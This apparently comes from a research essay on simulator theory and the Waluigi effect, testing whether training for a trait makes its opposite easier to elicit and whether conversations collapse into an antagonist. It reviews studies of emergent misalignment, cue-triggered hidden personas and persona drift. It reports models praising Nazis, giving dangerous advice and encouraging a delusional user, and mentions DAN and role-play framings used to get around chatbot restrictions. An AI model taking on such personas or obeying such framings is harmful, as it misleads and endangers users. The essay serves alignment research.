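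A defender of simulator theory can reply that the model simulates the whole situation that produced the text, not just the character. People rarely review films they haven't heard of, so the review's heading is strong evidence that the film exists and the character has seen it. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* likewise argues that a simulation corresponds to a distribution over processes that could have written the text, rather than to a single agent.

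This reply saves the theory by making it agree with next-token prediction again, so a critic can fairly ask why we need both descriptions. The best answer seems to be that the word "simulator" draws attention to a fact about the training data. Many writers with different aims and knowledge produced the text, so we should expect the same model to behave differently when the context suggests a different writer. "It predicts the next token" would also be true of a model trained only on one person's diary, but we wouldn't expect that model to vary in this way.

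Still, the word "simulator" can overstate what a model can do. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* points out that a system can be very good at predicting text and very bad at generating it. For example, a textbook might give the prime factors of a very long number. A model that can't find the factors predicts best by spreading its probability over many digits. Those predictions may be excellent for a system with its abilities, but if it has to write the passage itself, the factors will almost always be wrong.

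Many defenders also say that the theory was never meant to describe what happens inside the network. If so, the simulator is separate from its characters only in the trivial sense, and critics can accept that without giving up much of their position. Next-token prediction neither implies nor rules out a process in the network that selects or distorts characters, so finding one would be a further discovery.

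### Testing for a selector

*R²A* (2026) gives a way to state what such a process would do. It divides a model's behaviour into *selection*, the probability that the model adopts a particular persona given the situation and its instructions, and *realization*, the probability that this persona then behaves in a particular way. The model's overall behaviour is an average of the personas' behaviours, weighted by their selection probabilities, as in Nardo's formula. *R²A* notes that the division is functional, so a model needn't have a separate module for each part. Researchers can test the division by trying to change one part without changing the other.

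Take the hostile guard who talks about football and the friendly one who talks about his garden, and suppose that each appears in half of all conversations. A researcher amplifies some component, and the share of hostile replies rises from 50 to 74 per cent. That could happen in two quite different ways:

| | Football guard appears | His hostile replies | Gardening guard's hostile replies | All hostile replies |
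|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Component changes who speaks | 80% | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Component changes a trait | 50% | 90% | 58% | 74% |

She should sort the conversations by topic, because sorting them by hostility would hide the difference. If the football guard appears more often and both guards behave as before, the component selects characters. If the guards appear equally often but the gardening guard has become unpleasant, the component changes a trait. Finding one component of each kind, in the same model and with the same guards, would be the best evidence that the network separates selecting characters from changing their traits.

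*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) tests whether instructions about one attribute affect others by switching a persona's appetite for risk between high and low. The persona's decisions about risky sales should change, while its choice of phone case colour should stay the same. Without the sales question, an instruction that had no effect would pass the test. The researcher with the two guards therefore needs to check both that the targeted behaviour changes and that unrelated behaviour stays as before. The researcher should repeat both checks with several unrelated pairs of characters and with random directions of the same size.

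Passing would show that there is a selector, but not that it has a goal, since a predictor also needs to change characters when the text calls for it. To test for a goal, she could train a model to keep users talking, in a setting where half the users prefer a blunt persona and half a gentle one. She would then swap the two groups' preferences without changing what their early messages reveal about them. A router that pursues engagement should adapt to the swap within a conversation, while one that has only learned which persona to use with which kind of user should keep making the old choice.

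### If no selector turns up

As with traits and weights on characters, failing to find a selector would be only weak evidence that none exists. The network could spread selection over many features, or mix it with everything else so that no single edit can separate it. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names*, removing one feature rarely changed even a behaviour the researchers knew it was connected to, probably because other features carried the same information. A search that only removes features one at a time could therefore miss a selector.

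A null result also wouldn't show that the simulator is neutral. If post-training had spread the Assistant's preferences through the whole network, there might be no separate part left to find, and the coin flip would still come out in the Assistant's favour.

Researchers could learn more from a failed search if they first tested their method on planted routers. They might train several models to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and see how often the method finds the switch. Suppose the method never reports a router that isn't there, and the researchers start by giving an ordinary chat model a 50 per cent chance of containing one. If the method finds nine out of ten planted routers but nothing in the ordinary model, that probability falls to about 9 per cent. If it finds only two out of ten, the probability falls only to about 44 per cent. Both figures assume that a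 router that arose by itself would be as easy to find as a planted one, and it could well be harder.

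## Does the argument for collapse into an antagonist go through?

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo argues that ordinary text prediction is enough for the wrong character to take over, even without a selector that has its own goals. He imagines a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt shows him agreeing that croissants are terrible and that a patriot eats only a full English breakfast. Someone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel might believe Bob, or might suspect that he secretly loves croissants and is lying to satisfy a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast. Nardo calls the sincere Bob a "luigi" and the pretender a "waluigi", and expects a language model to give some weight to each.

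The post makes two claims about such pairs. The *elicitation claim*, which Nardo calls the "Waluigi effect", is that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. The *collapse claim* is that over a long conversation, the model tends to switch to the antagonist and stay there. A reply from September 2023, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, calls this the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture". Either claim could be true without the other. For example, users might easily bring out the opposite trait in a chatbot that never switches to it on its own.

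### Does training for a trait bring out its opposite?

Nardo gives three reasons for the elicitation claim. One is that rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants probably has more talk of them than a forum without the ban, and a model could learn to apply this pattern to rules it has never seen.

The inference works well for pink elephants because hardly anyone mentions them otherwise. It's less convincing for rudeness, which is common on forums with no rule against it. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* also points out that in some communities, such as Stack Overflow, trolling isn't much fun or isn't worth the trouble. And the reasoning applies most directly to prompts that state a rule, whereas post-training can reward polite replies without showing the model a rule about politeness.

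Another reason concerns the amount of information needed to specify a character. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits with a number for each, such as +0.8 for politeness and −0.7 for racism. Most of the information goes into specifying the traits, and reversing one of them only changes a sign. The difficulty of bringing out a character X is then

S(X) = −log₂ P(X)

where P(X) is the probability that the model gives to X, so a character with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10 bits. Suppose that a guard who is devoted to one obscure customs regulation costs 20 bits. Once a prompt has supplied him, a guard who secretly despises that regulation might cost only three more.

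*Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* argues that this saving mostly disappears for simple traits. A model that has read much of the internet can write an unkind character from a very short description, so making it kind first saves almost nothing. The calculation also leaves out the effort of overcoming the training. Suppose, with invented figures, that eliciting an unkind character takes five bits in a base model. After post-training, it might take one bit to reverse the kindness and eight more to overcome the training, so the unkind character would be harder to elicit than before even though it is easy to describe.

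Nardo's remaining reason comes from fiction. Viewers who meet Roger and Anita, the kind dog-lovers in *101 Dalmatians*, can guess that a cruel dog-hater will appear, and Cruella de Vil does, but Roger and Anita stay kind. This pattern could lead a model to predict a villain somewhere in the scene, but in a chat the villain could just as well be the user. For the Assistant to become the villain, the model would have to predict a different plot, in which the hero was only pretending to be good.

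A character's opposite can also be unclear. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* asks whether Gandalf's opposite is Saruman or Sauron, and whether a Christian preacher's is a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. A chatbot that answers every question with "plant :3" has no obvious opposite. Anyone testing the elicitation claim should therefore name the opposite trait in advance. Otherwise, almost any misbehaviour could count as a success.

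Nardo also argues that training on human ratings can't remove a pretender, because a pretender behaves well while people are watching. In an example from a commenter on the post, a model starts with a weight of one third each on Luigi, Waluigi (who only pretends to be good) and Bowser (an open villain). Training removes Bowser and has no effect on the other two, so Waluigi's weight rises to one half. This is perhaps the best case for the elicitation claim, since the pretender becomes more likely. But Luigi's weight rises just as much, and the total weight on bad characters falls from two thirds to one half.

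The pretender would become more likely relative to Luigi only if training favoured him. Another commenter asked how it could, since both give replies that earn the same ratings. Nardo answered by imagining characters who see others being killed off and become deceptive to survive, but that doesn't explain how the pretender would earn a better rating than Luigi.

### Why collapse might go only one way

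The collapse claim rests on a different argument. Suppose a border guard is either honest or corrupt. The corrupt guard has a 2 per cent chance of asking each traveller for a bribe, and otherwise acts like the honest guard, who never asks.

A single request for a bribe proves that the guard is corrupt, but each honest act lowers the odds that he is corrupt by only 2%, because a corrupt guard would probably have done the same thing. Nardo connects this to the asymmetry of KL divergence, the measure of mismatch that Yan and colleagues used in their steering tests. Its value depends on which of the two distributions being compared is the true one.

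Nardo concludes that antagonists are "attractor states", which a model eventually falls into and doesn't leave. As evidence, Nardo cites conversations from early 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became rude and never went back to being polite. But people are much more likely to publish a conversation in which a chatbot becomes rude than one in which it stays polite, so these examples can't show how often collapse happens.

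The asymmetry is real, but it doesn't imply that most conversations end with the antagonist. A corrupt guard will almost certainly ask for a bribe eventually, but an honest guard never will, however many travellers he meets.

### The antagonist's average weight

Suppose the model starts with a weight of 0.10 on the corrupt guard. The chance that he asks the first traveller for a bribe is 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent, and if he does, his weight jumps to 1. Otherwise it falls slightly, to 0.0982. The average of the two outcomes is

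0.002 × 1 + 0.998 × 0.0982 = 0.10

which is where it started. Ada's weight also stayed the same on average, and so does any character's, provided that the program samples the text from the mixture and the weights follow Bayes' rule. If *w* is the antagonist's weight, P_A(x) is the probability that he would produce the text *x*, and P(x) is the probability under the whole mixture, then

E[new weight] = Σₓ P(x) × w P_A(x) / P(x) = w Σₓ P_A(x) = w

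The P(x) terms cancel, and the antagonist's probabilities for all possible texts add up to 1. So the probability the model assigns to the guard being an antagonist can't rise, on average, just because the model continues writing.

| Travellers so far | Corrupt guard's weight if no bribe yet | Chance of a bribe by now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 8.7% |
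| 200 | 0.2% | 9.8% |

The chance of ever seeing a bribe can't exceed 10 per cent. The weight is 1 in every conversation that contains a bribe, so if more than a tenth of conversations contained one, the average weight would be above 0.10. The 0.2 per cent risk falls with each honest turn, because the guard looks more and more likely to be honest. The argument that collapse is inevitable depends on treating that risk as constant, which would give an 86 per cent chance of a bribe within 1,000 turns.

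A commenter on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* made this objection with an even simpler pair, one character who always writes "A" and another who writes "A" or "B" with equal probability. If they start with equal weights, the chance of ever seeing a "B" approaches 50 per cent but never exceeds it. Nardo conceded that the objection might be mathematically correct and that "attractor" might be the wrong word. A weaker claim still holds. The weight on the good character grows slowly and can be lost, while the weight on the antagonist can jump to certainty in a single token. The model might then never collapse into the antagonist, but if it did, it couldn't return to the good character.

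Nardo also suggested that training has already removed the antagonists who slip at random, leaving those who wait for a particular phrase. Honest turns would then be evidence against them only if the phrase had come up, so their weight could stay at 10 per cent throughout a conversation. But they wouldn't reveal themselves without the phrase, so whether the model collapsed would depend on what was said to it.

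Another commenter questioned why a model should give any weight to a character who stays good forever. This matters because the chance of eventual collapse is the total starting weight of the characters who would misbehave sooner or later. If every guard in the model's repertoire would eventually take a bribe, that weight is 1 and collapse is certain. The asymmetry argument doesn't establish the starting weight.

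### When the model forgets

Other commenters defended the collapse claim by pointing out that a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In a long enough conversation, the earliest turns drop out of the context, along with the evidence they contained. If the model in the "A" and "B" example can read only the last ten letters, the second character's weight can never fall below 1 in 1,025.

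In the border example, the corrupt guard's weight reaches 5 per cent after about 37 honest turns. If the context holds only 37 turns, each new honest turn then pushes out an old one, and the weight stays at 5 per cent. The risk of a bribe stays at 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent per turn, so over 1,000 turns the chance of seeing one is about

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The average weight is no longer constant. It rises from 5 per cent to about 5.1 per cent on the next turn, because a bribe would still raise the weight to 1 but an honest turn no longer lowers it.

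This reply works, but its force depends on the length of the model's context and of the conversation. With a context of 200 turns, the chance of a bribe within 1,000 turns is only about 13 per cent. Even if the weight stayed at 5 per cent, only about 2 per cent of 20-turn conversations would contain a bribe. One commenter thought the reported collapses came sooner than GPT-3's limited context would explain, and another suspected the early ones were cherry-picked.

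Forgetting can also restore the good character, since a request for a bribe eventually drops out of the context too. If the corrupt guard goes back to his old habits after asking, there is a 47 per cent chance that he won't ask again in the next 37 turns. The context would then contain no request for a bribe, and the corrupt guard's weight would return to 5 per cent. Collapse is permanent only if the antagonist keeps misbehaving often enough that the context always contains evidence of it. The commenter with the ten-letter example assumed that he would, since a character who has given himself away has no more reason to pretend. That seems plausible for a chatbot that has become openly hostile.

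Nardo accepted that a limited context favours antagonists but conceded that collapse into one isn't inevitable, because a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word forever. If each turn carried a 0.1 per cent risk of the antagonist taking over and a 0.3 per cent risk of endless repetition, only a quarter of very long conversations would end with the antagonist.

### Other ways the average can change

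The constant average also depends on the model writing all the text. In a chat, the user writes much of it and can choose lines that suit the antagonist. Nardo describes doing this to get around a chatbot's restrictions, by telling the character that the user belongs to a rebellion and has come to set him free. If a traveller's remark were five times as likely in a story about a corrupt guard as in one about an honest guard, it would raise the corrupt guard's weight from 10 to 36 per cent, and three such remarks would raise it to 93 per cent. A user could also choose remarks that favour the honest guard. The mixture therefore explains how someone could bring out an antagonist on purpose, but not why a model would collapse into one by itself.

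The program that draws the tokens can also change the average. Many programs have a "temperature" setting, which makes unlikely tokens rarer when set below 1 and more common when set above 1. We can estimate the effect roughly by treating the guard's first turn as a single choice between asking for a bribe and not asking. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a bribe falls from 0.2 per cent to about 0.0004 per cent, so the corrupt guard's weight will almost certainly go down. At a temperature of 2, the chance rises to 4.3 per cent, and the average weight after one turn is nearly 14 per cent.

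The model might not follow Bayes' rule. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models that learn from examples in a prompt have a property related to martingales, which are quantities whose average next value equals their present value. Any Bayesian learner must have this property if the order of the examples doesn't matter. They found violations in three experiments, and the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. These experiments weren't about characters, and they used models from 2024 or earlier. If models also depart from Bayes' rule in conversation, an antagonist's weight could drift up or down. So this result weakens the case against inevitable collapse but doesn't give us a reason to expect collapse.

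Finally, the jump to certainty assumes that a good character would never do what the antagonist does. Suppose the honest guard asks for a bribe in 0.1 per cent of his turns, perhaps because he is working undercover. A request then raises the corrupt guard's weight to only 69 per cent, and honest behaviour afterwards can lower it again. Commenters on the post listed familiar plots in which a character who seems bad turns out to be good, including gruff characters with a heart of gold and villains who had been brainwashed. Nardo replied that double agents probably have little weight, and that they would still be deceptive and give out forbidden information. This is a fair point about safety, since dangerous instructions are just as dangerous from a double agent. But if double agents have even a little weight, the model can still return to the good character.

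### A formal model of the elicitation claim

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, present a theorem that they call "Waluigi emergence". They treat a model's output as a combination of several components, each with its own probabilities for what comes next:

P(o) = (1/Z) × Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Here *o* is an outcome, such as the next token, Pᵢ is the distribution of component *i*, the weights βᵢ add up to 1, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they also add up to 1. This formula, called a logarithmic pool, amounts to averaging logits, so it produces the compromise between two guards described earlier rather than Nardo's mixture.

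Suppose that a friendly guard says something welcoming 80 per cent of the time and makes a threat otherwise. A hostile guard is welcoming 20 per cent of the time, and a neutral one 50 per cent. If their weights are 0.30 for the friendly guard, 0.10 for the hostile one and 0.60 for the neutral one, the pool is welcoming 56 per cent of the time. If the friendly guard's weight rises to 0.35 and the output has to stay exactly the same, the hostile guard's weight must rise to 0.15 and the neutral guard's must fall to 0.50.

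The theorem generalises this trade-off. For each component, Lee and colleagues define a profile *v*, which is the component's log-probabilities minus their average under the pool. Two components oppose each other if the inner product of their profiles, ⟨v₁, v₂⟩, is negative, meaning roughly that one favours the outcomes the other disfavours. They then raise the weight of the good component, H, by δ and require the pool's log-probabilities to change by no more than a small amount ε. If there is a single antagonist, W, and no other component loses weight, they conclude that the antagonist's weight must rise by at least

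(δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖) / |⟨v_W, v_H⟩|

where ‖v_H‖ is the length of H's profile. The formula leaves out a small error term.

As stated, the conditions of this special case can't all hold when the formula gives a positive number. The weights must add up to 1, so H and W can't both gain weight unless another component loses some. In the example, the neutral guard lost weight, but Lee and colleagues' special case doesn't allow neutral components to do that. The general theorem avoids this problem because it lets neutral components lose weight. It also lets components on H's side lose weight, and if they lose enough, the antagonist doesn't have to gain any.

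The requirement that the output barely change is a more serious difficulty. The formula gives a positive number only if ε is less than δ‖v_H‖, which is approximately the change that H's extra weight would cause by itself, so something has to cancel part of that change. But developers train a model to be friendly because they want its output to change. If the neutral guard gives 0.05 of his weight to the friendly guard, the pool becomes welcoming 59 per cent of the time and the hostile guard gains nothing.

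Lee and colleagues offer two reasons for keeping the change small. The first is that developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour during training, but the model could avoid moving too far by giving the good component less extra weight. The second is that a small change can preserve an arrangement in which every component does better in the pool than alone, as measured by its own log-probabilities. But they also prove that no such arrangement is possible when a model averages probabilities, as it does in simulator theory.

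The theorem also keeps the components fixed and changes only their weights, whereas real training could make the friendly guard friendlier. In proving another result, Lee and colleagues show that adjusting the components without changing the weights can produce any output that gives every outcome some probability. So a compensating antagonist is only one way to keep the output close to the original.

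Even when the antagonist's weight rises, he may not become easier to bring out. In the example, the guard makes threats exactly as often as before. We would also need to know how a hostile prompt changes the weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem compares two outputs at a single step, so we can't use it to predict whether a long conversation collapses.

In a further theorem, "Waluigi shattering", Lee and colleagues recommend bringing out the antagonist deliberately and then suppressing it. They prove that, for the same small change in output, this can reduce the probability of bad outcomes by more than strengthening the good component alone. It works because the antagonist's profile gives the developer a new direction in which to adjust the output. Any new direction that correlates with the bad outcomes would do, including one from an especially good character, so the result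 isn't specific to antagonists. The comparison also leaves out what it takes to bring out the antagonist.

Lee and colleagues call their analysis a theoretical baseline and say that its components needn't correspond to personas inside a trained model. To test whether the mechanism operates in a real model, researchers would first have to identify components in the model's activations that combine as the formula requires. They could then train the model to be friendlier, with a strong penalty on other changes, and check whether a hostile component gains weight while the model's replies stay almost the same.

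## What do experiments show about collapse into an antagonist?

The Bing transcripts that Nardo cited as evidence for collapse are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers have since made models misbehave under controlled conditions and looked at what changes inside them. Most of these experiments tried to answer other questions, though they are often cited as support for the Waluigi effect. Some bear on the elicitation claim, that training for a trait makes its opposite easier to bring out, and others on the collapse claim, that the antagonist takes over during a conversation.

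### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on insecure answers to 6,000 coding requests. The model became malicious on other subjects, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't do this.

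The experiment shows that a harmful character is available in GPT-4o and that a narrow set of examples can bring it out. But those examples were of bad conduct, and the elicitation claim is about what happens after training for good conduct.

Ordinary Bayesian updating would be enough to explain the result. Suppose a model gives a malicious Assistant a weight of 1 per cent, and unrequested insecure code is ten times as likely to come from a malicious Assistant as from a well-meaning one. Three examples of such code would then raise that weight to 91 per cent. This calculation does not depend on whether the model was trained to be kind.

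Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the elicitation claim in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They repeated this kind of training on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. If safety training makes the antagonist easier to elicit, the ordinary GPT-4o should become misaligned more easily than the helpful-only version. After training on bad advice, the two were about equally misaligned.

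The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, for inaccurate answers. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

So safety training seems to have made no difference in one case and given some protection in the other. This counts against the elicitation claim, though not decisively. The helpful-only GPT-4o already scored 7 per cent on the misalignment test before the bad advice, and it had still learned to be helpful. Nardo also had in mind bringing out a character with a prompt, which is different from retraining a model.

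### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues also looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activity of the model's features before and after the bad training. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on a set of test questions. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

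The most powerful of the ten was feature 10, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature. The features are numbered by how much their activity had risen. In text from the web, feature 10 is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the study.

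This is good evidence that a character-like quantity inside the network affects behaviour. It's less clear that the character is the Assistant's opposite. We would expect the opposite of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant to give false information, but steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Different kinds of bad training data also produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature.

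A few results hint at a character defined by opposition. One of the ten features is active on sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. In their written reasoning, the misaligned reasoning models sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as "AntiGPT". But they also mentioned a "bad boy" persona and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that users invented to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. A model could have learned about all of these from the web.

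Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four models with public parameters. Bad training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for safety and for the Assistant's identity. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in well-behaved models. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The harmful characters therefore seem to come at least partly from fiction and other writing that the models were trained on before they were trained to behave well.

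*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training also erodes the model's ability to tell characters apart. After training on harmful data, models answering questionnaires in assigned roles chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers varied more when they answered the same question again in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the differences between personas also occupied fewer dimensions of the activations than before. If this is right, some of the odd behaviour comes from the model blurring its characters together rather than from one antagonist taking over.

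### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, two groups published a way to reduce emergent misalignment, and both called it *inoculation prompting*. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Afterwards, they use the model without the instruction.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example. When the instruction was removed after training, GPT-4.1 still used capitals fairly often but answered in English. They then trained the model on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model learned to write insecure code but showed much less malice on other subjects. The persona selection model can explain this, since the instruction already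 accounts for the bad conduct.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, the other group (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings, including cheating on coding tests and agreeing with users who are wrong. Instructions that brought out the bad behaviour more strongly before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. This pattern did not hold for one base model, in which none of the instructions brought out the behaviour.

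Inoculation stops the bad data from replacing a good character that was mostly there already. The result can still look like the Waluigi effect in reverse, since a request for evil leads to a better-behaved model. Unlike the strategy that Lee and colleagues recommend, inoculation never penalises the bad behaviour.

The misalignment that remains after inoculation is more relevant to the elicitation claim. Tan and colleagues could still bring it out fairly easily with other instructions. Dubiński and colleagues found that even the instruction "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" made an inoculated GPT-4.1 misbehave. The same instruction had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

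In another experiment, instructions that meant the opposite of the training instruction also triggered the persona. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without any instruction, seven of the ten resulting models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1 per cent of replies. Those seven made the claim much more often when given the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

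This resembles Nardo's example of a forum where a ban on discussing pink elephants is a sign that people discuss them. But "When roleplaying, be funny!" also led some of the models to adopt the Hitler persona, as did instructions that shared only a few words with the one from training. The models seem to have responded to familiar wording, and it made little difference whether the instruction asked for the character or forbade him.

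### An antagonist who waits for a cue

Nardo suggested that training might leave behind antagonists who behave well until a particular phrase appears in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can behave like this. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual test questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When it was instructed to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25 per cent.

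A model that passes a standard test can still have a harmful character that appears in response to a cue. In this case, the researchers' own bad examples created the association with code, so the result doesn't show that good training produces such characters.

A further experiment suggests that training on good examples makes the cue less effective. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o already trained on insecure code and trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat. The more of these examples it was trained on, the less it misbehaved when given the cue. After 10,000 examples, the antagonist was much harder to elicit but not completely gone, since the model still misbehaved 0.41 per cent of the time with the cue, about ten times the rate without it.

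I think the strongest evidence for the elicitation claim would be good training that produced a bad character, and one experiment comes close. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) describes a model trained on benevolent goals that matched those of the Terminator in the film *Terminator 2*. When researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the murderous Terminator from the first film.

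In this experiment, the training examples showed a good character, but a short cue brought out the opposite character. This fits Nardo's argument that training supplies most of the information about a character and a small addition reverses it. But unlike most kind characters, the good Terminator has a famous evil double with the same name and face. The model may have learned that it was a Terminator, then inferred which one from the year. To test whether the effect is more general, researchers could train a model on the goals of a kind nurse, who has no well-known evil twin, and look for a similarly short cue that makes her cruel.

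### Drift away from the Assistant

The collapse claim is about what happens during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the chat models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, using five versions of the instructions for each role. They averaged the activations for each role to get one vector per role, much as one builds a persona vector. The *Assistant Axis* is the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors. A high reading on this axis means the model is close to its usual character. Roles like reviewer and consultant lie near the Assistant's end, while roles like bard and ghost lie towards the other.

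The researchers then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three chat models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about whether AI systems are conscious. Lu and colleagues call this movement *persona drift*.

Drift led to harm in some cases. Qwen wrote "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind" to a user with delusions about machine consciousness, and "I will be with you forever" to another who was withdrawing from other people. These replies are dangerous, but they sound more like a character who is far too devoted to the user than an obvious opposite of a friendly assistant.

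We also can't tell from a low reading on the axis which character the model has become, because the axis compares the Assistant with an average of all the other roles. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues pushed models far from the Assistant, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical, while Qwen often claimed to be human, with a birthplace and years of work experience.

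The model's position on the axis seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was before, so the drift doesn't look much like falling into a state that is hard to leave, either. The researchers used the content of each user message to predict where the model's next reply would lie on the axis. The messages explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The user's message may itself reflect the earlier conversation, though, so this doesn't fully separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of what came before.

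In one example, a user told Qwen to play a broker who sells inside information. Qwen's reading dropped, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked a series of ordinary how-to questions, and the reading climbed back to the Assistant's normal range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the samples, although it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. Lu and colleagues describe this as an "Assistant attractor", the reverse of what Nardo predicted. But this is only one conversation, and post-training had presumably made the Assistant unusually easy to return to.

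### Holding the Assistant in place

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the position on the axis affects behaviour. Their method, *activation capping*, leaves the activations alone unless the reading falls below a chosen minimum, τ:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation vector, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the reading. If the minimum is 10 and the reading is 4, the formula adds 6*v* to *h*, which raises the reading to 10. If the reading is 12, the formula leaves *h* unchanged.

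The researchers tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character who will agree to harmful requests. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss of performance on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the user messages from the harmful conversations, the capped models gave safer replies.

Moving away from the Assistant contributes to some harmful behaviour. But capping would suppress an antagonist, a pirate or an overly devoted companion, so its success doesn't show that the model was moving towards an antagonist. To test the collapse claim, researchers would have to choose the opposite character in advance and measure its direction separately.

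### Does the antagonist gain weight before he shows himself?

Suppose a language model is writing the lines of a border guard who has so far been honest. If the collapse claim correctly describes the model's internals, the model should already give some weight to the possibility that the guard is corrupt, and that weight should affect what it writes next.

A researcher could write several hundred openings in which the guard behaves honestly. She would measure the activations along a persona direction for corruption at the last token of each opening, then sample 200 continuations of each and count how many contain a request for a bribe. Since all 200 continuations of an opening start from the same activations, the measurement can only predict the proportion that contain a bribe request.

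To find out what weight a reading represents, she could include openings that state the odds, for example that one guard in ten at this crossing takes bribes. She could then compare the corrupt guard's estimated weight with that of a guard who has an unrelated flaw, such as boasting. She could also compare it with the same model's estimate before honesty training.

The result would support a hidden antagonist if his weight were higher than in these comparisons, and if openings with higher readings led to more bribes. The reading should also predict bribes better than a second language model that sees only the text, since an opening may contain hints that a careful reader would notice. Subtracting the direction should make bribes rarer. The result would count against the claim if the reading predicted bribes no better than the second model did, or rose only after the guard had asked for money.

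She could also track the weight over time. Under Bayes' rule, it should slowly fall during a long run of honest turns, so a rise would be evidence for a pull towards the antagonist that the rule doesn't explain.

There is some evidence that activations can reveal misalignment before it appears in answers. When Wang and colleagues made 5 per cent of the training data bad, the toxic persona feature became more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. In both studies, though, the later misbehaviour followed training on bad examples, and neither tested whether activations could show that an honest character was about to start misbehaving in a conversation.

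### Does training for a trait bring its opposite closer?

Researchers could test the elicitation claim by measuring, in bits as Nardo does, how hard it is to bring out two characters before and after training a model to be generous. One character would be stingy, the opposite of the trained trait, and the other would be boastful, which has little to do with generosity. Researchers should choose both characters before seeing any results.

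The comparison with the boastful character matters because training may make every character except the Assistant harder to reach. Suppose both characters cost five bits before the training, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 32. The possible results include these invented ones:

| Stingy character afterwards | Boastful character afterwards | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 5 bits | Training made the opposite easier to reach, as Nardo claims |
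| 6 bits | 9 bits | The opposite became harder to reach, but less so than an unrelated character |
| 9 bits | 6 bits | Training protected against the opposite in particular |
| 3 bits | 3 bits | Training made the model easier to redirect in general |

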